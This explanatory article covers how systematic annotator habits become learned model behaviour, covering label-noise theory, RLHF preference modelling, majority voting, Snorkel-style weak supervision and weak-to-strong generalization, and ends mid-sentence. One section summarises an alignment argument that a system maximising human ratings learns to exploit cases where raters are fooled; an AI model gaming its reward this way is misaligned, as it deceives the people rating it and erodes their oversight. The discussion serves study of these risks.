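# How annotators' systematic habits become learned model behaviour

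## Labels, annotators and two kinds of error

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule from examples paired with answers. The answers are called labels, and whatever supplies them is an annotator. An annotator can be a person paid to label pictures, another model, or a hand-written rule, such as one that marks every email containing "free money" as spam. Annotators get some labels wrong, and the harm depends partly on how many are wrong and partly on whether the errors are scattered or follow a pattern. When most annotators of a dataset share a habit, their labels contain an unintended pattern that can't be distinguished from the task using the labels alone.

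### Three forms of supervision

The simplest case is a photograph labelled "cat" or "dog". Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that the standard method is to search a set of candidate rules for the one that disagrees least often with the labels in the training data. If the labels are correct, the frequency of disagreement estimates how often the rule will be wrong about new photographs. If some are incorrect, it measures only disagreement with the annotators, and Diochnos gives the two quantities different names ("risk" and "disagreement rate"). Training a neural network follows the same principle, with a smoother penalty. It adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the recorded label more probable, so the correct answer affects training only through the label.

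A class label picks one item from a fixed list. Language models also learn from demonstrations, which are responses that people write to show what a good answer to a prompt looks like. Training makes the model more likely to produce that text. In a pairwise preference, a rater, meaning an annotator who scores or compares model responses, reads two responses to the same prompt and records the better one. Annotators' habits can enter through any of these three forms. For example, annotators may regularly confuse one class with another, overuse a turn of phrase when writing demonstrations, or favor confident answers when comparing responses.

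### From preferences to a policy

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations. They then collect preference data, which are records of which of two responses each rater chose, and train a reward model on them. The reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to a response y given a prompt x. Finally, developers train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting point. They can control how hard to optimise by setting the balance between reward and penalty.

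Raters record choices, so the second stage needs some way of getting from choices to scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 raters in 100 pick an answer that opens with a compliment over the same answer without one, the best-fitting scores put the answer with the compliment about one point higher, whether or not the raters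 had a good reason.

The formula assigns a single score to each response and treats disagreement between raters as noise around it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk doubt that this is always safe. They hypothesise that long or distressing work shifts what raters reward, though they have only proposed a way to test this and have no measurements yet. Their statistical point does not depend on stress. Influences that vary independently from rater to rater and centre on a stable preference average out as the data grow, but a persistent bias in one direction can survive aggregation even if every rater works alone.

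### Uniform, class-conditional and input-dependent errors

Researchers classify label errors by what the chance of an error depends on. In uniform flipping, the chance is the same for every item, as when an annotator hits the wrong key on one photograph in twenty, whatever the photograph shows. With K classes and an error rate δ, the correct label appears with probability 1 − δ and each wrong label with probability δ/(K − 1). With ten classes and a 20% error rate, each wrong label therefore appears about 2% of the time.

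In class-conditional flipping, the flip rate depends on the true class. Annotators might record 10% of wolves as dogs but only 1% of dogs as wolves, with every photograph of a wolf equally likely to be mislabelled. A table of probabilities describes the whole process, with one row for each true class and one column for each recorded label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that neither of these models accounts for the properties of individual examples.

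The third kind of flip depends on the input. For example, annotators may record a wolf as a dog when it stands next to a person, but seldom otherwise. The probability of the recorded label then depends on both the true class and the particular photograph. Theorists often assume a limit on this kind of error. Diochnos defines one such limit, called Massart noise, for two classes. The error rate may differ between inputs but must stay below one half for each, so the correct label is always the more likely one. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), which gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example of input-dependent error, imposes a related condition that the recorded label must carry information about the true one at each input, not just on average. Both conditions are assumptions about annotators, and a strong enough shared habit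 violates them.

Human errors seem to resemble the third kind most, although the direct evidence is modest. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) trained a pool of imperfect image classifiers and used their predictions as simulated human labels. They compared these with real labels for 10,000 small photographs, each classified by about 50 people. The people were wrong only about 5% of the time, so the researchers duplicated human errors until the error rate matched that of the simulated labels. At the lowest noise level, the distance between the simulated and human labels was 0.180, compared with 0.196 for class-conditional flips and 0.207 for uniform flips, where 0 means identical distributions of labels. The order was the same at the two higher noise levels. But the gaps are small, and even the best simulation was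 still some distance from the human labels.

Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Applied papers often describe label noise as "completely at random", "at random" or "not at random", but Diochnos warns that there is no agreed division between the three. An earlier taxonomy by Frénay and Verleysen puts errors that depend on the input under "not at random", a category that Diochnos reserves for errors an adversary chooses. The word "systematic" is also ambiguous, since *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* applies it to confusion between whole classes.

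A random error is a wrong label whose probability, given the true label, does not depend on the input. This covers both uniform and class-conditional flips. A systematic error is a wrong label that recurs on inputs or responses with a particular property. A shared habit is any systematic tendency common to most annotators of a dataset, whether or not it counts as an error.

### Mistakes, conventions and disagreements

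It can be hard to tell whether an annotation habit is an error. To train a program that locates objects in images, annotators draw a rectangle around each object, and they might all leave a margin of a few pixels. The loose boxes follow a convention if the instructions asked for a margin, but they are all mistakes if the instructions asked for tight boxes. The rectangles are identical in both cases, so inspecting them can't show whether the habit is an error. That requires a standard outside the labels, such as the written instructions, a physical measurement, or the model's intended use.

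Real datasets differ in this way. *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* (Liao, Acuna and colleagues, 2024) compares street-image datasets made for self-driving research. Boxes around construction vehicles include the hydraulic arms in the Waymo dataset but not in nuImages, so the nuImages boxes are smaller. The project page shows six images whose labels for cyclists and bicycles look inconsistent, though each is correct under its own dataset's rules. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) found that datasets also define classes differently. A police motorcycle is a "police vehicle" in nuImages and a "motorcycle" in Cityscapes, while Waymo has a single vehicle class that covers five Cityscapes classes. Models learn these conventions too. Liao and colleagues observed that the part of a detector that proposes boxes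 does so in the style of the dataset it was trained on, and they based their method for converting labels on this observation.

The number of errors found in a dataset can vary greatly with the definition of an error. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel four well-known image datasets, marking every visible object. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, the new labels contain 60% more objects than the original ones. Some of that gap reflects a difference in convention, because the new annotators also labelled regions that KITTI's makers had designated "don't care". Under a broad definition of an error, the objects missing from the original labels came to 57% of the number originally labelled. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the new annotators strongly agreed on, the figure fell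 to 2.4%.

The new standard also reflected its annotators' habits. They saw a suggested class for each object, and on some datasets they chose that class more often than people who saw no suggestion. Penquitt and colleagues discovered this by collecting a small set of labels without suggestions, and corrected for it.

Disagreement complicates matters further, because two annotators can give different labels and both have good reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate such cases from mistakes. Their task was natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later each of them judged all the reasons, their own included, without being told who had written which. A label counted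 as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their reason. By this test 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, spread over 188 of the 500 pairs. Plenty of disagreement remained: the pairs kept an average of 1.5 labels each. (The researchers had drawn the pairs from a set that earlier annotators had already disagreed about, so neither figure describes the task in general.)

One of their examples pairs the claim that low marginal costs could bring what a newspaper charges for each preprint down to 5 or 6 cents with the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two of the other three found the reasoning sound. Whether the label counts as an error or a legitimate reading therefore depends on who judges it. A bigger problem for shared habits is that the procedure can't catch a misreading that all four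 annotators share. If they all misread a kind of sentence in the same way, each will approve the misreading in the second round, and it will pass as the correct label with perfect agreement.

Errors are even harder to identify in preference data. A fact-checker can confirm that a rater made a mistake by picking an answer with a false statement, but a rater who picks the longer answer may be lazy, following the guidelines, or looking for more detail.

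### The worry in the alignment debate

In most applications, a habit shared by annotators makes a model somewhat less accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that in very capable AI systems it could be catastrophic. Point 20 of his *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill humanity, starts from the claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that predicts human ratings as well as possible must therefore predict these errors too, including the higher scores people give when they are fooled. It then learns an inaccurate picture of what humans want, even if it learns perfectly from their feedback. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised those ratings would kill the people who gave them. On his account, the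 problem comes from the raters and their circumstances, so a better learning algorithm would not remove it.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about point 20, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic, rather than just losing some value where it is wrong. The other replies that "bias" is a misleading word, because an approximation that was slightly off everywhere would do no great harm, whereas human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations and strong optimisation is liable to end up in them. The first participant is only partly persuaded, and wonders whether a very large and varied set of examples might specify the concept on every dimension that matters.

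Experience with neural networks suggests a rather different expectation. In 2021, Gu and colleagues described a field divided over noisy labels. Much research tried to repair the damage from them, while other papers, including one by Rolnick and colleagues from 2017, held that deep learning tolerates independent random errors without special treatment. Gu and colleagues' prominent example of this optimism was weak supervision, which means training on cheap, imperfect labels from rules, heuristics or weaker models. They suspected that the harm depends on the problem, and found that it was greater when one class was rare and when the network had no earlier training. If networks can learn well despite many wrong labels, flawed ratings might be expected to do no more than make an AI system somewhat worse at its job.

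These two expectations concern different errors. The optimistic results that Gu and colleagues mention are for label flips that are independent of the input, whereas Yudkowsky's raters repeatedly make mistakes on the same kinds of case. His conclusion applies to perfect learning and perfect maximisation, and actual training falls well short of both. The two sides differ on how much of a regular error a real network learns from its labels, and on how far optimisation then pushes a policy toward the cases where the ratings are wrong.

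## Why consistent errors do not average out

Label errors do lasting damage when they change which label is most common for some kind of input. Otherwise they mostly slow learning, and enough data makes up for them.

Let η(x) be the probability that an input x truly belongs to the positive class, for example that a comment is toxic. This probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the text doesn't always determine whether a comment is toxic. To make as few mistakes as possible, a classifier should label a comment toxic when η(x) is above one half and harmless when it is below.

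### How flips change the best decision

Even unlimited training data reveal no more than how often annotators call each kind of comment toxic. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive this frequency from the flip rates. Suppose annotators mark a truly toxic comment harmless with probability a(x), and a truly harmless one toxic with probability b(x). The probability of a "toxic" label is then

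η̃(x) = (1 − a(x)) η(x) + b(x) (1 − η(x))

The first term covers toxic comments that keep their correct label, and the second covers harmless comments that lose theirs. If every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong, this becomes

η̃(x) = (1 − 2ρ) η(x) + ρ, or equivalently η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − ½)

When ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so η̃(x) and η(x) fall on the same side of one half and the best decision is the same as it would be without the flips. The flips only move each probability closer to one half. With ρ = 0.2, a comment that has a 90% chance of being toxic gets the toxic label 74% of the time, and a comment with a 10% chance gets it 26% of the time.

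The limit is higher with more classes. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the most probable class remains the most common label as long as the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, this limit is 90%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that some deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as their training data grow, at any uniform error rate below this limit. The proof covers networks that would learn the correct class probabilities from unlimited data.

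Class-dependent flips are less benign. If a and b are different constants, the "toxic" label is the more common one wherever

η(x) > (½ − b) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose annotators mark 30% of harmless comments toxic and never err the other way. The classifier then flags comments whose true probability of being toxic is above about 0.29, instead of 0.5, so it flags some that are probably harmless. It still classifies clear-cut comments correctly as long as both error rates are below one half. The ranking of comments also stays the same, because the learned probability η̃ rises with the true probability η whenever the error rates a and b sum to less than 1. A developer who knows both rates can therefore correct for the errors by moving the cutoff, in this case by requiring a learned probability of 0.65 instead of 0.5.

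When the flip rate ρ(x) depends on the input, the factor becomes 1 − 2ρ(x). Where the rate exceeds one half, the factor is negative and the best decision for the noisy labels reverses, however accurate the labels are elsewhere. Menon and colleagues proved that if flips are equally likely in both directions and the rate is below one half everywhere (the Massart condition), the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones.

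The guarantee applies only to a cutoff of one half. A moderator who wants to remove only comments that are at least 80% likely to be toxic needs to set the cutoff on the learned probability at 0.74 where annotators err 10% of the time, and at 0.56 where they err 40% of the time. No single cutoff works for both, so a habit too weak to change any decision at a cutoff of one half can still distort decisions at a stricter one.

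### A habit that affects 6% of labels

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 comments, 2,000 are toxic and 8,000 are harmless. Of the harmless comments, 1,000 are in a dialect that the annotators tend to misread, and they mark 600 of these toxic. They make no other errors. Real toxicity datasets contain similar patterns. The last column shows the expected results if the annotators had instead flipped 20% of all labels at random.

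| Comments | Number | Toxic labels with the shared habit | Toxic labels with 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Harmless, in the dialect | 1,000 | 600 | 200 |
| Harmless, other | 7,000 | 0 | 1,400 |

With the shared habit, only 600 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, or 6%. A classifier that gets every comment right disagrees with those 600 labels, while one that calls all 1,000 dialect comments toxic disagrees with only 400. Training selects the second classifier because it fits the data better, even though it is wrong about 10% of all comments. Its error rate is higher than the annotators' because it mislabels every dialect comment, while they mislabel 60% of them. With random flips, more than three times as many labels are wrong, but the correct label is still the majority in every row, so the best-fitting classifier makes no mistakes.

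This result assumes plenty of data and a classifier that can tell the three groups apart. A cruder model that couldn't distinguish the dialect from other harmless comments would correctly classify all 8,000 as harmless, because only 600 of them were labelled toxic. The example also assumes that nothing in the text predicts which dialect comments the annotators marked toxic. If they had reacted to particular words, a flexible enough model would learn those words and reproduce the 600 errors instead of making 1,000.

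Collecting more comments of the same kind makes a model more likely to learn the wrong rule. If each dialect comment has a 60% chance of being wrongly labelled toxic, a training set with 11 of them has about a 25% chance that most of their labels are correct. With 101 such comments the chance is about 2%, and with 1,001 it is negligible.

Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem if the same annotators labelled the test set. The wrong classifier would agree with 96% of the test labels, while the perfect classifier trained on randomly flipped labels would agree with only 80% of similarly flipped test labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that random label errors raise a model's measured error without necessarily making the model worse. In an experiment with artificial labelling errors, *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) found that when the training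 and validation labels shared the same errors, validation scores stayed high even though true performance had degraded.

An annotator with higher overall accuracy can produce a worse estimate. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to estimate a drug's effect on the risk of a side effect, with a true value of 1.0. An annotator that flipped 15% of labels at random gave an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators with about 94% accuracy did worse because each missed side effects mainly in one group. The one that missed them among treated patients gave 0.37, and the one that missed them among untreated patients gave 1.43. Random errors also biased the estimate, pulling it toward zero. They can shrink the measured size of an effect even when they leave every yes-or-no decision unchanged.

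### What no learning method can recover

A better algorithm might seem able to spot the error, but there is a limit to what any method can learn from the noisy labels alone. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measured how strongly the noisy labels point to the right answer at each input. The strength is zero wherever they point to a wrong one. Let ε be the share of inputs where the strength is no more than some level κ, and n the number of training examples. For the hardest problems of this type, every learning method has an expected error, beyond that of the best possible classifier, of at least roughly

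(1 − 1/K) ε + a term proportional to 1/(κ√n)

Only the second term shrinks as data accumulate. Zhu and colleagues also proved that training on the labels without correction comes close to this bound, with an excess error of at most ε plus a similar shrinking term. They tried this on a benchmark of real human label errors, fitting a simple classifier to the features of a pretrained network, and got the best results to date.

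In the dialect example ε is 10%, and the uncorrected classifier errs on exactly that share. The bound for two classes is 5%. To reach it, a learner would have to guess at random on dialect comments, but nothing in the labels shows that they are untrustworthy there. Im and Grigas (2023) similarly found, in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, that learning from noisy samples alone is impossible without some clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. The Massart condition is one such assumption.

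### Why voting can make it worse

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several for each item and keep the majority. Suppose three annotators each err 30% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when all three err or when exactly two do:

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.027 + 0.189 = 21.6%

With nine such annotators the figure falls to about 10%. On the dialect comments, however, each annotator has a 60% chance of answering "toxic", and the same calculation gives

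0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

Nine annotators would raise the chance of a wrong majority label to about 73%. Voting amplifies whichever answer is already more likely, so adding annotators with the same habit makes the labels worse.

Voting also helps less when annotators err on the same items, even if each is usually right. If three annotators, each with a 30% error rate, always made the same mistakes, the majority would still err 30% of the time. Statisticians summarise this loss with an effective number of annotators, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the actual number of annotators and r is the average correlation between two annotators' errors.

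Recent measurements for language models that act as judges give low values. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families do natural language inference on 1,000 sentence pairs, taking the majority view of 100 people as correct. By this formula the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8% and far below the 94% or so that Kohli predicted for independent voters. The models shared a habit of wrongly answering "contradiction", which made up 51% of the confusions on the pairs that all nine got wrong, although contradictions were only 16.5% of the correct answers.

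More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted answers. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. This effective number of judges does not predict a panel's accuracy. Those three models' vote was right on 93% of the pairs, the best result of any panel in the comparison.

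### Experiments with random and systematic errors

Much of the early optimism about noisy labels came from experiments with random labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for every clean one, only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random, yet a network still recognised over 90% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was over 85% with ten random labels for every clean one.

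Rolnick and colleagues suggested that random label errors cancel during training because each step averages the adjustments from a batch of examples. Adjustments from random labels point in different directions, while those from correct labels add up. The network still needs more correctly labelled data as the noise increases. With ten random labels for each clean one, it needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, and with fifty it needed about 10,000.

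They also skewed the wrong labels toward particular classes. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one, as the derivation predicts. But the wrong label depended only on the true class, not on the image, so these experiments did not test a habit like the one in the dialect example.

With less data, errors concentrated on one class can noticeably reduce accuracy well before they reach a majority. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a text classifier on 2,818 short messages, such as support requests, that a language model had written and labelled. With clean labels, it was 86.9% accurate. Replacing 20% of the labels with random alternatives lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Replacing 20% with one fixed, easily confused alternative for each answer lowered it by 7.4 points. Each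 figure comes from a single training run, and Khan and Misri did not test whether the concentration of the errors or the similarity of the answers caused the harm.

*Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell, 2023) describes a network trained to recognise pneumonia in children from 1,000 chest X-rays with artificial label errors. In one condition, the researchers flipped between 5% and 25% of the labels in both classes. In the others, they flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in one class only, giving the same total number of errors. The network's performance declined at about the same rate in each case (p = 0.74 for the difference), which at first seems to contradict the distinction between random and consistent errors.

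Hibi and colleagues called the one-sided errors systematic, but they chose the affected images at random within the class. Such class-dependent flips leave the ranking of inputs intact. They scored the network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random pneumonia image above a random normal one. AUC depends only on the ranking, so the theory predicts equal declines. Hibi and colleagues acknowledged that real readers' biases may depend on the image, and wrote that a bias shared by all readers would be nearly impossible to correct.

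In brain scans, errors repeated in the same form did more harm than random ones. For *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) trained networks to outline tumours and altered the outlines in the training data. Warping each outline at random reduced the overlap between predicted and true tumours by only 4% to 6%, even when the warps were unrealistically large, with control points moving by 20 pixels or so. Shifting every outline by the same distance reduced the overlap by about 10% when the shift was just 5 pixels, and by about 53% in three of the four networks when it was 30 pixels. Cutting away the left side of every tumour reduced the overlap by 5% to 8%. Cutting out a rectangle of random size and position had no measurable effect, although it also removed half the tumour on average.

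That comparison somewhat understates the harm from random errors. Vorontsov and Kadoury drew a new warp each time the network trained on an image, so the distortions could average out within a single image, whereas a human annotator usually outlines a tumour once. When they instead assigned some outlines to the wrong images and left them there throughout training, this did much more harm than discarding the same images.

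A newer study of heart ultrasound found the same pattern, with smaller differences. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) used 500 images in which experts had outlined three structures of the heart. They added errors to a share of the training images, sometimes to randomly chosen structures and sometimes in the same way to the same structure. Random errors had little effect. Systematic errors did more harm when they shrank the outlines or merged one structure into another, but had little effect when they left part of the left ventricle unlabelled. A standard network still performed well with systematic errors in up to half of the images. This fits the majority rule, because correct outlines are at least as common as wrong ones up to that point.

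Input-dependent errors can do more or less harm than random ones, depending on the task. Gu and colleagues compared the labels from their simulated annotators with random flips at the same error rate, using five training methods. Most methods did worse with the simulated annotators on two tasks with two classes, but better with them on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Gu and colleagues suggest that the annotators' mistakes on the two-class tasks fell mainly on ambiguous images, which carry the most information about the boundary between the classes. On CIFAR-100, the annotators mostly confused similar classes, such as two kinds of mammal, and left the broader distinctions intact.

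## Errors repeated by labelling rules and weaker models

A labelling rule makes the same mistake every time the same situation occurs. A rule that marks every email containing "free money" as spam also marks charity appeals and news stories that use the phrase. Almost all of a rule's errors are therefore systematic, as are many of the errors made by a small model that labels data for a larger one. Developers use both because the labels are cheap and because a model trained on them often makes fewer errors than the labels contain. Whether the trained model repeats an error depends largely on how easily it can learn that error.

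### How data programming works

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, proposed a way to build a training set from many imperfect rules. One of their examples is the task of deciding whether a sentence in a scientific paper says that a gene causes a disease. One rule looks up the pair in a database of known links, another applies a rough heuristic to many more sentences, and a third combines the two approaches. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, turned the method into a working system with three steps:

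1. People write the rules as short programs. Each rule either labels an example or abstains. Snorkel runs every rule on every unlabelled example and records the votes.
2. A label model estimates the accuracy of each rule. It has no correct labels to check against, so it relies on how often the rules agree and disagree. It then combines the votes on each example into a probability, giving more weight to the rules with higher estimated accuracy.
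3. A final model, usually a neural network, trains on the examples with these probabilities as labels.

The final model can classify examples that no rule covers. In a task to identify chemicals that cause diseases, none of the 33 rules labelled a sentence that linked magnesium to myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, but the trained network identified the link. On four public datasets, Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of the performance achieved with large hand-labelled training sets.

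The simplest label model assumes that the rules err independently. Once the true label y is known, one rule's mistake gives no information about whether another rule is also mistaken:

P(λ₁, …, λₘ | y) = P(λ₁ | y) × … × P(λₘ | y), where λᵢ is the vote of rule i

Under this assumption, the 2016 paper proves that the final model improves with more unlabelled examples at the same rate as an ordinary model does with more labelled ones. The proof also requires that, once the votes are known, nothing else about the example helps predict its true label. Systematic errors like those in the dialect example violate this condition, because knowing that a comment is in the dialect makes a "toxic" label much less credible.

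### Two rules that rely on one keyword

Suppose half the emails in a collection are spam and three rules vote on every email. Rules A and B both look for "free money", so they always agree, and they are right 70% of the time. Rule C checks the sender against a list and is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of A and B.

Two independent rules with accuracies α and α′ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

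agreement = αα′ + (1 − α)(1 − α′), or equivalently 2 × agreement − 1 = (2α − 1)(2α′ − 1)

Three rules give three such equations, which the label model can solve for the three accuracies, assuming the rules do better than chance. The table compares the result with what it would be if A and B erred independently.

| | A and B independent | A and B share a keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between A and B | 58% | 100% |
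| Agreement between A and C | 66% | 66% |
| Agreement between B and C | 66% | 66% |
| Estimated accuracy of A and B | 70% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of C | 90% | 66% |

With the shared keyword, the label model estimates that the two worst rules, A and B, are perfect, so its labels always match theirs. Those labels are right 70% of the time, while rule C alone would have been right 90% of the time, and the final model learns to classify emails containing "free money" as spam. The mistake can't be detected from the votes, because they would look the same if A and B were perfect. If A and B disagreed on 5% of emails, their estimated accuracy would still be about 97%.

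Adding more labelling rules doesn't necessarily help. Ratner and colleagues describe a set of ten rules in which five are identical and right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates accuracies of 100% for the identical rules and 50% for the others.

Snorkel therefore searches the votes for pairs of rules that agree suspiciously often, and corrects for the double counting. In one test, Ratner and colleagues pooled 125 rules that different people had written for the same task. With the correlations included, the label model reached an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's rules. (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into a score out of 100.)

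This search can't find an error that all the rules share. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, point out that if the truth shifted by some amount and every annotator's error shifted equally in the opposite direction, the labels would stay the same. Disagreements therefore show how annotators' errors differ, but not how much error they have in common.

### What a few clean labels are worth

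Researchers reported that later weak supervision methods produced models much more accurate than the rules' own labels. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested five methods on eight English text datasets and found that these gains depended on correct labels set aside for tuning, for example to decide when to stop training. When they used weak labels for tuning instead, the trained models were barely more accurate than the weak labels, and no better than models with randomly chosen settings.

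A developer who has correct labels can also train on them directly. When Zhu and colleagues did this with the full tuning sets, the resulting models beat every weak supervision method in almost all cases. They then compared direct training on fewer clean labels with COSINE, one of the best weak supervision methods. COSINE did better with fewer than five clean labels per class, but with ten, direct training was already better on three of the four text classification datasets. For a harder task, finding names in text, direct training needed about 400 correctly labelled sentences on one dataset, only 0.3% as many as COSINE had with weak labels.

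Developers can train on the weak labels first and the clean ones afterwards. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this matched or beat more elaborate methods. But with 50 clean labels per class, or 500 cleanly labelled sentences for finding names, adding weak labels improved results by less than 1% over clean labels alone on six of the eight datasets.

The clean labels helped most when about half of them matched the rules' weak label for the same example, and performance fell substantially when more than 70% did. This makes sense if the rules' errors are systematic, since a clean label that agrees with a rule does nothing to correct those errors.

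Pretraining also offered some protection against the rules' errors. A language model pretrained on 100 billion words initially predicted the correct labels better than the weak ones, though it had seen only weak labels for the task. With further training, it increasingly repeated the rules' errors. Models pretrained on one or ten million words fitted the weak labels sooner and struggled to outperform them.

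Zhu and colleagues caution that weak supervision may be more useful in languages without strong pretrained models, and that most of their weak labels came from simple rules. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) also compares weak supervision with training only on the clean tuning labels, but it uses more realistic tasks, and its results are more favourable to weak supervision.

### Learning from a weaker model

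The annotator can also be a model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI expected that people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they studied a stand-in for that situation by having small language models supervise large ones.

They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for the student's performance. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

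PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. In one experiment with photographs, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2%, and a student trained on correct labels 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly all the experiments, but by very different margins. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size. The method worked worst on the task closest to RLHF, which was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, as reward models do. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task.

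Students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. On a task with two possible answers, a student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, but Burns and colleagues' students often agreed noticeably more. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

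Larger students copied fewer errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's mistakes may be hard for a pretrained model to fit from limited data. They doubt the same would hold for human mistakes, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and may become very good at predicting what people will say.

Burns and colleagues reduced copying by also training the student towards its own confident answers:

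loss = (1 − w) × (mismatch with the weak label) + w × (mismatch with the student's own current answer)

The weight w rose during early training to 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the method raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It had little effect or did some harm on certain tasks, especially when the two models were similar in size.

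### Supervisors with different kinds of error

To isolate the effect of error type, Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features, using a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes, and it ended up hardly better than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of randomly flipped labels, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

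They then added random flips to the labels of a supervisor whose errors the student could reproduce. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so the student had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Another test trained large language models on several sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors in different places. Some sets had random errors, while others had errors on the longest or shortest questions, or on questions that a well-trained model found easy or hard. Performance varied widely between the sets. The large models learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned the errors of a real small model. When the errors were random, the large models often kept improving throughout training.

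In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into each prompt as an opinion, so the student only had to repeat it. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Even when they also trained the student towards its own confident answers, PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

### When students inherit systematic errors

Recent theory makes the role of copying more precise. Li and Cai split a supervisor's error into a part e∥ that the student can represent and a part e⊥ that it can't. For a student that learns the closest linear fit to its labels, the mean squared errors are

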